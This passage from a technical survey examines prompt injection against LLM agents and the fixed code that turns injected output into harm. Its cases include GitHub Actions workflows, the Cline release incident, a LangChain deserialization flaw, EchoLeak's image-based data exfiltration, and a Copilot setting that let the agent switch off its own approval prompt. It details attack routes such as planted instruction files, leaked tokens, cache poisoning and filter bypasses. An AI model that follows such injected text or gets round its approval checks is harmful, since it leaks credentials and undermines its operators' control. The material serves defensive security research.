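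Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of ScopeGate's policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation. If the model could add accounts to the approved list, the text that led it to propose the attacker's account could also lead it to approve that account first.

The rule also covers less obvious routes. It forbids an operator from filling the allowlist from a model's summary of old emails, or letting the agent fetch a new policy from an address the model can influence. It even forbids using a policy that a model drafted before deployment.

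*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a less strict system called Progent, in which a model drafts and updates the rules while ordinary code enforces them. A solver (a program that compares logical rules) checks whether an update would widen the agent's privileges, and any widening needs approval. An attacker who influenced the model could then tighten the rules, which might stop the agent working, but couldn't loosen them without someone's consent.

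Progent's approach seems a reasonable compromise where policies are too long to write by hand, provided that the person approving a change understands it. For a short list of payout accounts, a model's help saves almost no work, and the strict rule is the better choice. Prompt injection alone wouldn't justify banning models from drafting rules before deployment, since a model that has read no outside text can't have been injected, but Mellafe Zuvic also wants ScopeGate to restrain models that somebody tampered with during training, which could write a bad rule at any time.

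### The reply that authorization is the integrator's job

LangChain's published position is consistent with the audit's findings. Its vulnerability reporting page states that frameworks "are not designed to protect against a model being manipulated", and that prompt injection counts only as a way to exploit a real flaw in the framework's code. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way their permissions allow, and to limit those permissions. *docs* (Kennedy, 2026), a draft threat model for LangChain written two months before the audit, lists schema validation as the framework's check on tool arguments and places their "semantic meaning" outside the framework's control.

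LangChain can't determine which accounts belong to a merchant, so it has to leave the allowlist to the developer. But it could block a payment tool until the developer had written a policy for it, as ScopeGate does. That would inconvenience people building prototypes, but if a developer forgot the policy, the agent would stop working instead of paying strangers.

The reply is also weaker for finished programs than for libraries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that a developer who imports a library decides what privileges the resulting program has. Local agents such as OpenClaw come as finished programs and run with all the privileges of the user who starts them, so there is no integrator to add the missing check.

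LangChain has since made the check easier to add, but hasn't made it the default. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a component that pauses chosen tool calls until a person approves, edits or rejects them. In newer versions, a developer can set a condition on the arguments, for example to pause only refunds above £50. Tools the developer hasn't listed run without a pause, which is the opposite of ScopeGate's rule.

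The condition runs again after the reviewer answers. If it no longer calls for a pause, the component ignores the answer and the tool runs, even if the reviewer rejected the call. LangChain therefore tells developers that the condition must return the same result for the same call. A condition that reads a changing value, such as the day's total refunds, could break this requirement even though its code is deterministic.

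### Checks inside the payment service

Mellafe Zuvic audited Stripe's public toolkit but not Stripe's own servers, which now run some checks by default. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, when an account holder tags an API key as belonging to an agent, the default rules require a person to approve refunds, payouts, outbound payments and several other actions. The account holder can delete these rules or add conditions, such as an amount. They can also require approval for a change of bank account, the action closest to the audit's example, but the default rules don't cover it.

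Stripe also runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an agent using a person's login needs that person's confirmation for refunds and some transfers. The server will stop accepting API keys without the agent tag in December 2026.

The confirmation depends on the action as well as the tool's name, because a single tool, `stripe_api_write`, now creates refunds and performs many other operations. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes an earlier refund agent whose code pauses for approval before any call to a tool named `create_refund`. The current server lists no tool of that name, so an integrator's own check that looked only for it would never trigger.

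Some designers think detailed decisions belong in the service anyway. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), a gateway in front of the tools controls whether a caller may reach a tool, and the system behind it controls which data the caller may access. That system holds the records, so it can often check more than the orchestrator can. But it has the weakness Close identified, because the merchant's credential doesn't show who chose the new payout account. Stripe's approval step helps because it brings in someone who might notice the change.

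### How far the audit's findings extend

One independent researcher did the audit and also wrote the control and the attacks on it. The audit covers particular versions of code that changes often. These limits seriously weaken the figures for ScopeGate, but they matter less for the finding about defaults, which anyone can check by reading the same versions. The fixed model reply in the demonstration doesn't weaken that finding either, because the demonstration was about what the framework does after a bad reply. A real model would only have made the result less repeatable.

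Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached the same conclusion from a partly different set of systems. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of the model, and LangGraph did not block the agent's out-of-scope tool calls. They also inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and found no built-in authorization. The MCP specification, which they read as well, ties each access token to one server but doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, so they have an interest in finding a gap. Still, LangGraph now has two audits with the same result, while the other frameworks have one each.

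Integrators may have added their own checks, so neither audit shows how many working agents lack one. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had replaced their framework's authorization features with custom code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) used automated analysis to search 67 agent code repositories for operations such as running commands or writing files. It found 23,866 such operations and detected a possible guard for only 12.88% of them.

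That percentage is not alarming by itself, because the analysis can miss guards that the program has. Cui also examined 22 behaviours closely enough to reproduce them. Twenty had guards and did not qualify as vulnerabilities, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was awaiting disclosure. The 22 weren't a random sample, so they don't give a rate for the rest. Researchers have to examine agents in real deployments to find out how often content from outsiders reaches a privileged action.

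## Automated build pipelines: a scan of deployed workflows, live tests and incidents

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs scripts in response to events in a code repository. Many of these scripts now call a language model, and the files that define them are often public, so researchers can inspect thousands of working orchestrators. The framework audits did not attempt this.

### How GitHub Actions works

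A workflow is a file in which a repository's maintainers set out what to run and when. It starts when a specified event occurs, such as somebody opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A workflow contains one or more jobs, each a series of steps that run on a machine called a runner. Each step either runs commands in a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) or calls an action (a reusable component that may come from another repository).

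GitHub gives the workflow the details of the event, including the title and body of an issue. A step can save an output for later steps and jobs to use. The run also receives a token, a credential whose permissions determine what the workflow may change in the repository.

Automated build pipelines are a clear test of whether content can subvert fixed code, because the trusted input *t* and the untrusted content *u* are easy to tell apart. The workflow file, the settings and the stored credentials belong to *t*, and an outsider can't edit them. The text of an issue belongs to *u*, and anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository.

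Malicious text can subvert a fixed build script even when no model is involved. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious posts that the security company Radware found in 61 public repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on September 1, 2026. They could work only where a workflow pasted an outsider's text directly into shell code. Radware found evidence that the injected commands ran in two cases, but couldn't say whether they altered any code.

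The usual remedy is to pass the text to the shell as a variable, so that the shell treats it as data. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in much the same way. But a maintainer who takes this precaution with a stranger's issue might still paste a model's summary of it directly into a command.

### From an issue to a label

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an outsider's text can take effect. In a prompt-to-agent flow, the text reaches the prompt of a model that has tools, and the model may misuse them. In a prompt-to-script flow, the text influences the model's output and an ordinary script later acts on that output, so the model doesn't need any tools.

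Their main example contains both. It is a simplified version of the issue labeler in `openai/codex`, the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and it works like this:

1. Somebody opens an issue, which starts the workflow. A setting that controls who may run the agent admits everyone.
2. The first job inserts the issue's title and body into a prompt that asks Codex to choose labels and return them as JSON.
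3. The job saves Codex's final message as an output.
4. A script in the second job parses the JSON and extracts the list of labels.
5. For each label, the script runs GitHub's command for adding a label to an issue.

The parser and the loop work as their author intended, but an outsider who influences Codex's answer still chooses the labels. This is outcome (c), a planned action with a value that somebody else picked. The harm is small, partly because the issue number comes from the event and not from the model, so the script can mislabel only the issue that the outsider opened.

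An example workflow that Google published for its Gemini CLI agent lacked this protection. It sorted issues in batches, so the model returned issue numbers as well as labels. The workflow validated the labels but never checked that the numbers belonged to the batch, so one issue could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. As with Quarkslab's medical assistant, the workflow already had the trusted value it needed for this check. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after their report.

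A template from GitHub had a more serious fault. The workflow asked a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. GitHub inserted the summary into the text of a shell command before the shell interpreted that command, so part of a summary could run as a command with the workflow's token. This is outcome (b), an action nobody planned, and essentially the same fault as in Radware's two cases, except that here the text passed through a model first.

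GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary as a variable. But maintainers had already copied the old version into their own repositories, and 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues reported still used it.

### Following taint through a model

Wang and colleagues searched for these flows with TaintAWI, a program that analyses workflow files without running them. It marks data that an outsider may have influenced as tainted. It starts with the event fields that outsiders can write, such as an issue's body, and then extends the mark to wherever the workflow copies the data, including through variables, scripts and the outputs one job passes to another.

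Ordinary taint analysis loses the trail at a model because no line of code copies the prompt into the reply. TaintAWI therefore has an extra rule. For a model call *A* with prompt input *p* and output *o*:

tainted(*p*) ⇒ tainted(*o*).

TaintAWI treats every output of a model call as tainted if an outsider may have influenced any part of the prompt. It reports a prompt-to-script flow when a tainted output reaches an operation that can change something, such as editing an issue or uploading code. It reports a prompt-to-agent flow when tainted text reaches the prompt of a model with tools. Before reporting either kind of flow, it discards any path that the workflow's access checks would stop an outsider from starting.

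The rule is deliberately cautious. It shows only that an outsider may influence the output, not that they can make the model produce a particular value. This caution seems right, since nobody can prove that a model will ignore a given text. For the same reason, TaintAWI doesn't count a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injections as a defense.

Most of TaintAWI's findings depend on its rule for model outputs. Without that rule, the program found only 103 of its 496 confirmed cases and no prompt-to-script flows, in which a script acts on a model's output. Four rival tools each found between 66 and 78 of the 496. None found a prompt-to-script flow, because none had a rule for model outputs. Wang and colleagues had given two of the tools, the general analysers Argus and CodeQL, a list of prompts to watch but not the output rule.

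The comparison therefore shows how much the rule matters, not that TaintAWI is better in every other respect. It also covers only cases that TaintAWI found. Wang and colleagues reviewed 400 alerts that only the rival tools raised and found 13 real cases that TaintAWI missed. The rival tools raised thousands of alerts, so the total missed could be considerably larger.

### What the scan found

TaintAWI scanned 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and reported 519 as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 519 and confirmed 496, or 3.7% of the workflows scanned. Of the confirmed cases, 419 contained a prompt-to-script flow and 103 contained a prompt-to-agent flow; 26 contained both.

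In 393 cases, then, the only dangerous flow ran through a fixed script. Nearly all of these must have used GitHub's AI Inference action, which normally just sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply. The model had no tools, so restricting its tool access would not have helped.

"Confirmed" means that the researchers read the workflow and judged that an outsider could exploit it. They did not test this with an attack. The model in a given workflow might not have followed the injected instruction, and some of the workflows may have been inactive. Of 343 previously unreported cases, Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 in repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 presumably had neither.

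Of the 26 maintainers who responded, 24 accepted or fixed the problem, which lends the findings some support. OpenAI acknowledged the report on the issue labeler. But in 102 of the 187 priority cases, the repository had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability, so the researchers first had to ask the maintainers to open one.

Many of the effects are minor. In 391 cases, the workflow could change something on GitHub, which includes adding labels and posting comments, both of which maintainers can reverse. Shell or tool execution covers 307 cases, but a script that adds a label also runs in a shell, so outsiders could not necessarily run any command they liked in those workflows. Only four cases involved sending data out over the network.

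The figures may also have changed since the scan in spring 2026. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports that GitHub has made many changes to Actions over the past year in response to attacks on software suppliers.

### Who may start the model

TaintAWI found a tainted path in 881 workflows before accounting for access checks. In 362 of them (41.1%), an effective guard prevented outsiders from starting the model. The action supplied a guard in 335 workflows, while the workflow's own author had written one in only 56, and 29 had both.

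Most protection therefore came from the reusable action, but few actions offer it. Of the 1,033 that Wang and colleagues examined, 453 accepted a prompt and 371 returned a model's output, but only 21 could check who had started the run.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action are among the few that can. By default, both run only for people with permission to change the repository, according to Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report from the security company Aikido. A maintainer has to switch this check off to admit everyone. Dividing the confirmed cases for each action by the number of workflows using it gives these rough rates:

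| Action | Can check who started the run | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The difference is large, but the check may not explain all of it. Maintainers use these actions for different jobs, and summarising new issues is open to strangers by design. The 93 copies of GitHub's faulty template also account for part of AI Inference's figure. Still, as in the framework audits, developers mostly keep whatever protection they get by default.

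A check on who may start the run can be faulty. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes ways to bypass such checks in some non-default configurations, letting any outsider start the model. Even if the check works, a project that wants help sorting strangers' issues can't restrict the service to its own members.

### The recommended repairs

Wang and colleagues recommend that actions check the caller by default, separate the maintainers' instructions from outside text, and return restricted outputs where possible, such as a validated set of labels. They advise maintainers to give tokens only the permissions the job needs, to require approval for runs that outsiders start, and to check the model's output against a fixed list before a script uses it.

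A fixed list of allowed labels would be easy to write for the issue labeler and would not make it less useful. The list should exclude any label that means a maintainer has approved something, because some workflows check for such labels before they proceed. No useful list exists for free text such as a summary, so the script has to treat that text strictly as data.

They also advise maintainers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This suggestion looks weaker, because the agent would still read the same text. When Daelman tested Claude Code with its check on outsiders switched off, it was "almost always possible" to leak a privileged token, even if the agent had fetched the text itself. The change might even hide the problem from a scanner that traces text into prompts, since there would be less text to trace.

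Daelman also says that Codex becomes vulnerable only if a maintainer loosens both the setting that admits outsiders and another that limits what the agent can do on the runner. That may be true of attacks through the agent's own tools. But in the issue labeler, admitting outsiders was enough, because the script that applied the labels ran outside the agent and was not subject to its limits.

### When an outsider's file becomes the operator's instructions

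You can't tell from reading a workflow whether a real model would follow the injected text, or whether something else on the runner would stop the attack. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., June 2026, later revised) tested this by running real workflows. Its software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits a malicious issue or pull request, examines what happened, and then deletes the repository.

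The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent. Not every scenario applied to every workflow, so they attempted 23 combinations. Of these, 15 succeeded with at least one model, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. These agents are widely used. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 to the Codex Action and 1,600 to the Gemini CLI Action.

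The most important attack depended on two ordinary steps. Coding agents look in a repository for an instruction file with a standard name, where the owners describe the project's conventions. The agent's software loads this file as instructions from the operator, with more authority than the text of a pull request. But a workflow that reviews a pull request starts with a checkout step that copies the code, including the proposed changes, to the runner. If an outsider's changes include an instruction file, the agent's software loads it as if it came from the operator.

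Both steps are deterministic and work correctly. The checkout step has to copy the proposed files so that they can be reviewed, and the loading step has to give the instruction file some authority for the owners' conventions to have any effect. Together, they place content that belongs to *u* in *t* before the model reads any of the pull request.

Isbarov and colleagues delivered the same attacks through the pull request's description and through an instruction file, and the change in standing had a large effect on the models. Seven models fell for at least one instruction-file attack. In 10 of the 14 comparisons on those models, the attack succeeded through the file but failed through the description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model tested, fell for both. All of these models have since been superseded,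 so current ones may behave differently.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the software has loaded such a file, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owner wrote. The two models that resisted could not have known who wrote the file, but they may have recognised that its instructions were suspicious. A model would have more trouble with a harmful instruction that looked like a normal project rule.

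Some of the attacks leaked credentials. By default, the checkout step saves the run's token in a file on the runner, where an agent that can read files may find it. In other attacks, the instruction file narrowed the scope of the review, and the agent failed to mention a security flaw. Claude did report the flaw when the file was absent. A reference monitor between the agent and its tools has no harmful tool call to block here, because the harm is an omission from the review.

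The results were similar on two other platforms. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on the code-hosting services GitLab and Hugging Face, and the instruction file succeeded in all five runs of each.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues also measured several defences, using nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five honest review tasks:

| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that still succeeded |
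|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not save the token at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three of the above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Review only pull requests from listed authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four of the above | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

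Not saving the token takes one settings change and had no downside in these tests, so it makes sense for any workflow that doesn't need the saved token later. Removing Markdown files works because the instruction files in these attacks were in that format. This fix is fragile because providers keep adding places their agents load instructions from. Gemini CLI, for example, also loads custom commands from files in another format, which Isbarov and colleagues did not test.

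Two attacks still worked when all three technical measures were combined. In one, a misleading pull request description influenced the review. The other ran up the owner's bill for the model. In the most expensive run measured, a single pull request cost the owner $1.11 and the attacker nothing. The main cause of this expense is the fixed trigger, which starts a paid model for anyone who submits a change.

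The author allowlist blocked all nine attacks, but only because they all came from people who weren't on it, and it prevents anyone else who isn't on it from using the service. Restricting the agent to giving advice prevents automatic merges, but a maintainer could still believe a misleading review.

GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider starts. Isbarov and colleagues left this out of the comparison because they were studying fully automatic review. Withholding approval prevents all of these attacks, but an approved run is as exposed as it would be without the requirement.

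The tests ran each combination only five times, and five failures are statistically compatible with an attack that works up to 43% of the time. For Google's workflow, the researchers also replaced the default trigger with one that gives outsiders' pull requests access to the repository's stored credentials. Google documents this option with a security warning. The theft of the owner's Gemini key depended on that change.

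### What simulated tests miss

Researchers usually test prompt injection with simulated tools, because live tests are slow and require building infrastructure. Isbarov and colleagues recreated their tasks in three simulated test suites, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with those from live tests on GitHub. The comparison covered 69 channels, each a combination of an attack task, a model and an honest task. On GitHub, the attack succeeded in 14 channels and failed in the other 55.

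AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 real successes (71.4%) and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 failures. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure for all 69 channels, so they missed all 14 successes. Their predictions still matched the results on GitHub for 79.7% of the channels, more than AgentDojo's did, because 55 of the 69 were failures.

The misses came from fixed components that the simulators did not reproduce. In several attacks, the model followed the injected text and looked for a credential where the real checkout step would have saved it. The simulated runner had no credential file there, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. The false alarms occurred because the simulators lacked a real runner's restrictions on network access and on what the agent's commands can read.

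The comparison establishes that a simulated test can show whether a model follows an injected instruction without showing the consequences. To show those, the simulation has to include the specific ordinary code that turns the model's action into harm. The percentages do not measure how unreliable the three suites are in general, because the suites' designers never meant them to represent a build pipeline, and Isbarov and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that depend on the state of a real runner. The 14 successes also come from only a few attacks, repeated across models.

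Ordinary code can also prevent harm by accident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack on a workflow that repairs failed tests, and the attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. When it was tried from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because its starting condition reads a field that GitHub leaves empty when a change comes from an outsider's copy of the repository. Nobody appears to have designed the field as a defence, and a simulator that omitted this detail would not have predicted the result.

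### PromptPwnd and the permitted command

One of the faults Daelman reported in December 2025 was in Google's own repository for Gemini CLI. A workflow there used Gemini CLI to sort new issues. It put each issue's text in environment variables, which protected the shell, but not the model, from malicious text. The agent could run only commands on a fixed list, as advocates of deterministic safeguards recommend.

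However, the list of permitted commands included one for editing issues, and the run had access to several credentials. An outsider's issue could lead the agent to use that command to write the credentials into the issue's public text. Nothing checked what the agent wrote with the command, so the workflow had tool gating but no per-call authorization.

Daelman demonstrated the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and no real credentials leaked. Google fixed the fault within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had such workflows, but doesn't name them. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for the problem.

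Later reports describe similar faults with wider consequences. In Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, researchers started from a public issue and gained editing rights over a Google Cloud project. They exploited a broken list of permitted tools in Google's Gemini CLI Action and a leaked credentials file. Levi's *GitLost*, a report from the security company Noma, describes a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows service. An issue in an organisation's public repository could lead the agent to disclose data from the organisation's private repositories.

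### The Cline release

None of these demonstrations harmed users, but an incident at Cline reached them. In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow's token allowed little more than reading the code and writing to issues, so a successful injection might have seemed a small risk.

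The issue workflow was connected to the rest of the project through its cache as well as its token. GitHub lets jobs save files in a cache so that later jobs don't have to download them again, and the issue workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that an attacker who could run commands in the issue workflow could plant altered files in the cache. The release workflow, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline, would then load them.

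The cache was the fixed component that passed the effect on to the release workflow, which requested files by a key calculated from the project's list of dependencies. A matching key showed that the files were meant for those dependencies, but not who had saved them. Like Hardy's compiler, the release workflow used its own authority on something a less trusted party had supplied under the right name. It contained no model, and restricting the issue workflow's token did not affect it.

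Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, after reproducing the injection on a copy of the repository. Cline didn't act on the report. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan's published account of the flaw, lists several further attempts to reach the company before he made the flaw public on February 9. Cline then removed the issue workflow within 30 minutes. It also stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows and began to replace its credentials.

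One of those replacements failed because staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the JavaScript package registry where Cline publishes its command-line tool. On February 17, somebody used the exposed token to publish an unauthorized version of the tool. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for. The version was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, as reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no other changes in the package, and its editor extensions were not affected.

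SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly established how the attacker obtained the token. The issue workflow is the most likely route. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly runs between January 31 and February 3, before the flaw became public, but could not tell how the person responsible had got in. The incident therefore proves that someone misused a release credential. A prompt injection probably started it, but this is unconfirmed.

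The last fixed component in the chain was npm, which accepted the release because the token was valid. StepSecurity noticed that somebody had published this version by hand from a user account, and that it lacked the signed record that normally links a Cline release to its source code and build. A stricter rule could have caught both. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reports that Cline has since moved its npm publishing to a system in which the release workflow proves its identity to the registry.

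Khan advised Cline to remove shell access from the agent that reads issues, and not to use shared caches in any workflow that holds release credentials. Removing shell access would have made the injection much less useful to an attacker. Avoiding shared caches would have protected the release workflow from any compromised job that could write to the same cache, whether or not that job used a model.

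## Vulnerability reports: parsers, renderers, settings files and allowlists

Ordinary code has also turned a stranger's text into harm outside build pipelines. In 2025, researchers reported similar faults in four other systems. In each one, injected text could influence a model's output, and fixed code then trusted that output too much. The weak point was a parser in an agent framework, a renderer in an office assistant, a settings file in a programming assistant and an allowlist in a sales platform.

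### Data that LangChain read back as an object

Programs often save an object from memory, such as a message or a prompt template, as text. This is called serialization, and rebuilding the object from the text is called deserialization. LangChain marks each object it saves with a reserved key. Its loading code builds an object where it finds that key and leaves other content as plain data.

This works only if plain data never carries the mark. When data from elsewhere happened to contain the reserved key, LangChain's writing functions should have escaped it, or wrapped it so that the loader would still treat it as data, but they didn't. Cyata (2025), the security company that discovered the flaw, points out that it was hard to notice because the escaping code was missing rather than wrong. The code had been missing for two and a half years in one of the most closely examined agent frameworks.

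A LangChain application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself. A model's reply comes with extra fields, which prompt injection can influence. LangChain saved these fields and read them back during routine work such as streaming, logging and keeping a message history. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), lists 12 vulnerable patterns of use and describes the reply fields as the most common attack route.

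When given a false object, the loader by default filled in secrets from environment variables, where programs commonly keep passwords and API keys. It could also build objects of certain approved types, using values the attacker had chosen. Most of these types do nothing when built, but Cyata found one that contacts a network address, so an attacker could receive a secret without seeing the model's reply. Cyata did not find a way to run arbitrary code through the loader alone. That would have required the application to fill in a template later.

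The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-68664 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Cyata reported it on December 4, 2025, and LangChain published its advisory on December 24. Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 add the missing escape. By default, the loader now also accepts fewer types of object, rejects templates that can run code, and doesn't read secrets from the environment. These new defaults are at least as valuable as the escape, because they limit the damage if somebody finds another way to pass data off as an object.

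The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Cyata, LangChain had about 98 million downloads in the preceding month. That figure is a poor measure of exposure, since an application was at risk only if it used one of the 12 patterns on data that an outsider could influence.

### Recognising input before acting on it

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, gave a general description of this kind of fault long before LangChain existed. A sender turns a message *M* into a signal with an encoding function *E*, and a receiver recovers it with a decoding function *D*. An attacker has an opening wherever

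*D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*,

because the receiver may then do something the sender didn't expect. In LangChain, *E* was the writing function, *D* was the loader, and *M* was plain data that contained the reserved key. The message went in as data and came out as an object. Both functions were deterministic, so this happened every time.

Their remedy is called language-theoretic security. A designer first writes a grammar, a set of rules defining exactly which inputs are valid. A parser then checks the whole input against the grammar before any other code acts on it, and rejects whatever doesn't fit. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, use the term "shotgun parsing" for the opposite habit of scattering checks through the code that processes the input. A program written that way may have already acted on part of an invalid input when a check fails.

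Momot and colleagues also advise against quietly repairing invalid input. An orchestrator that fixed a model's malformed JSON before using it would break this rule. They also advise against giving one field two meanings. Their example is a 2015 flaw in NTP, the protocol that computers use to set their clocks. A field filled in by the sender selected a cryptographic key, but it could also mean that no authentication was necessary. LangChain's reserved key had a similar double role, since the same structure could hold either data or an instruction to build an object.

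The input in the LangChain case was valid JSON, so checking for valid JSON would not have helped. Sassaman and colleagues make the same point about SQL injection, where the attacker's query is valid SQL but not a query the application is meant to send. The grammar has to describe what the particular program expects. For the support desk, that means JSON with exactly three fields, in which `route` is one of three words and `amount` is a whole number no greater than 100.

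Even a correct check can fail if the code that acts on the input reads it differently. Momot and colleagues cite the Android Master Key bugs, in which one component verified the signature on an app's package and another installed the app. The two interpreted the package differently, so an attacker could get Android to verify one set of contents and install another. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both.

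The support desk would have this problem if its check and its payment code parsed the model's answer separately. If an answer contained `amount` twice, the check might read the first value and the payment code the second, and a refund above £100 could go through. The desk should parse the answer once and pass the result to both.

When a system needs two parsers, its designers would like to prove that the parsers agree. For complex formats, whether they agree is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every pair of grammars. A method does exist for deterministic context-free languages, which are roughly the formats that a parser can read from left to right, using a single stack as memory, without guessing. Momot and colleagues therefore recommend using nothing more complex, and say that JSON can stay within this limit. They admit that developers could hardly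 apply the method by hand, and suggest generating parsers from the grammar instead.

To estimate how many vulnerabilities this approach could prevent, they reviewed 47 from January 2015 to June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Surprisingly few of these concerned cryptography itself. They judged that avoiding the bad habits they describe would have prevented 35 of the 47. That figure may be generous, because they advocated the approach and judged each case in hindsight.

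An agent can use this method to protect the code that reads the model's answer, but only against answers of the wrong form. A well-formed answer that approves a £90 refund for an undamaged kettle would still pass. The method can't protect what the model reads, because no simple grammar separates an honest email from one that contains an injection.

### EchoLeak and the image that sent data out

A renderer turns text into what the user sees on the screen. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about an organisation's emails and files, and writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for links, images and headings. When the renderer displays an image, the user's browser automatically fetches it from the address in the Markdown. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) relied on this to send out data that Copilot had written into an image's address.

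Microsoft had three safeguards against this. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the report of the team at Aim Security that found the flaw, explains why each one failed:

- A classifier, itself a trained model, looked for injections in incoming text. It missed an email that read like instructions to its human recipient.
- A filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers. It recognised only some of the ways in which Markdown can express them, while the renderer also recognised others.
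- The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites. One of the approved sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a further address on the caller's behalf.

The filter and the browser's list were both deterministic. Like Android's signature check, the filter failed because it read the text differently from the code that acted on it. The list failed because Teams acted as a confused deputy. The list correctly approved a request to Teams, which then used its own network access to contact a server the list would have refused.

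An attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages and retrieved files. The victim didn't have to click anything but did have to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May. Both companies disclosed the flaw on June 11. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

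Ravia thinks the central fault is what Aim calls a scope violation, in which text from outside the organisation leads the model to use data from inside it. Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges borrowing those of a more powerful one, as happened at Tymshare. The comparison is sound, but it doesn't show that the flaw should be fixed at the model. Aim developed guardrails against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to look for the fix there. Microsoft's own record of the flaw, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, classifies it as an older kind of fault, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in output that another component will use.

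Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it, then filtering the model's output and restricting where the client can send requests. Marking the text may reduce the number of successful attacks, but it depends on the model following that instruction. Preventing the client from fetching any address the model wrote would close this channel, whatever the email contained. Some images would be missing, which seems a minor loss for an assistant that mostly answers questions in words.

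Dongol's formal model treats EchoLeak as a breach of secrecy but not of integrity, because Copilot's answers could contain images anyway.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which an email could lead the agent to visit a web address that contained data from the user's inbox. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Securing the client would not have stopped the attack, because the request came from the provider's servers and not from a renderer on the user's computer. A designer therefore has to find every component that can contact an outside address, including the agent's own browsing tool.

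### The approval setting that Copilot could change

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. In GitHub Copilot's agent mode, this permission prompt served as the reference monitor, but a setting in a file in the project folder could switch it off, and Copilot could write to files in that folder without asking.

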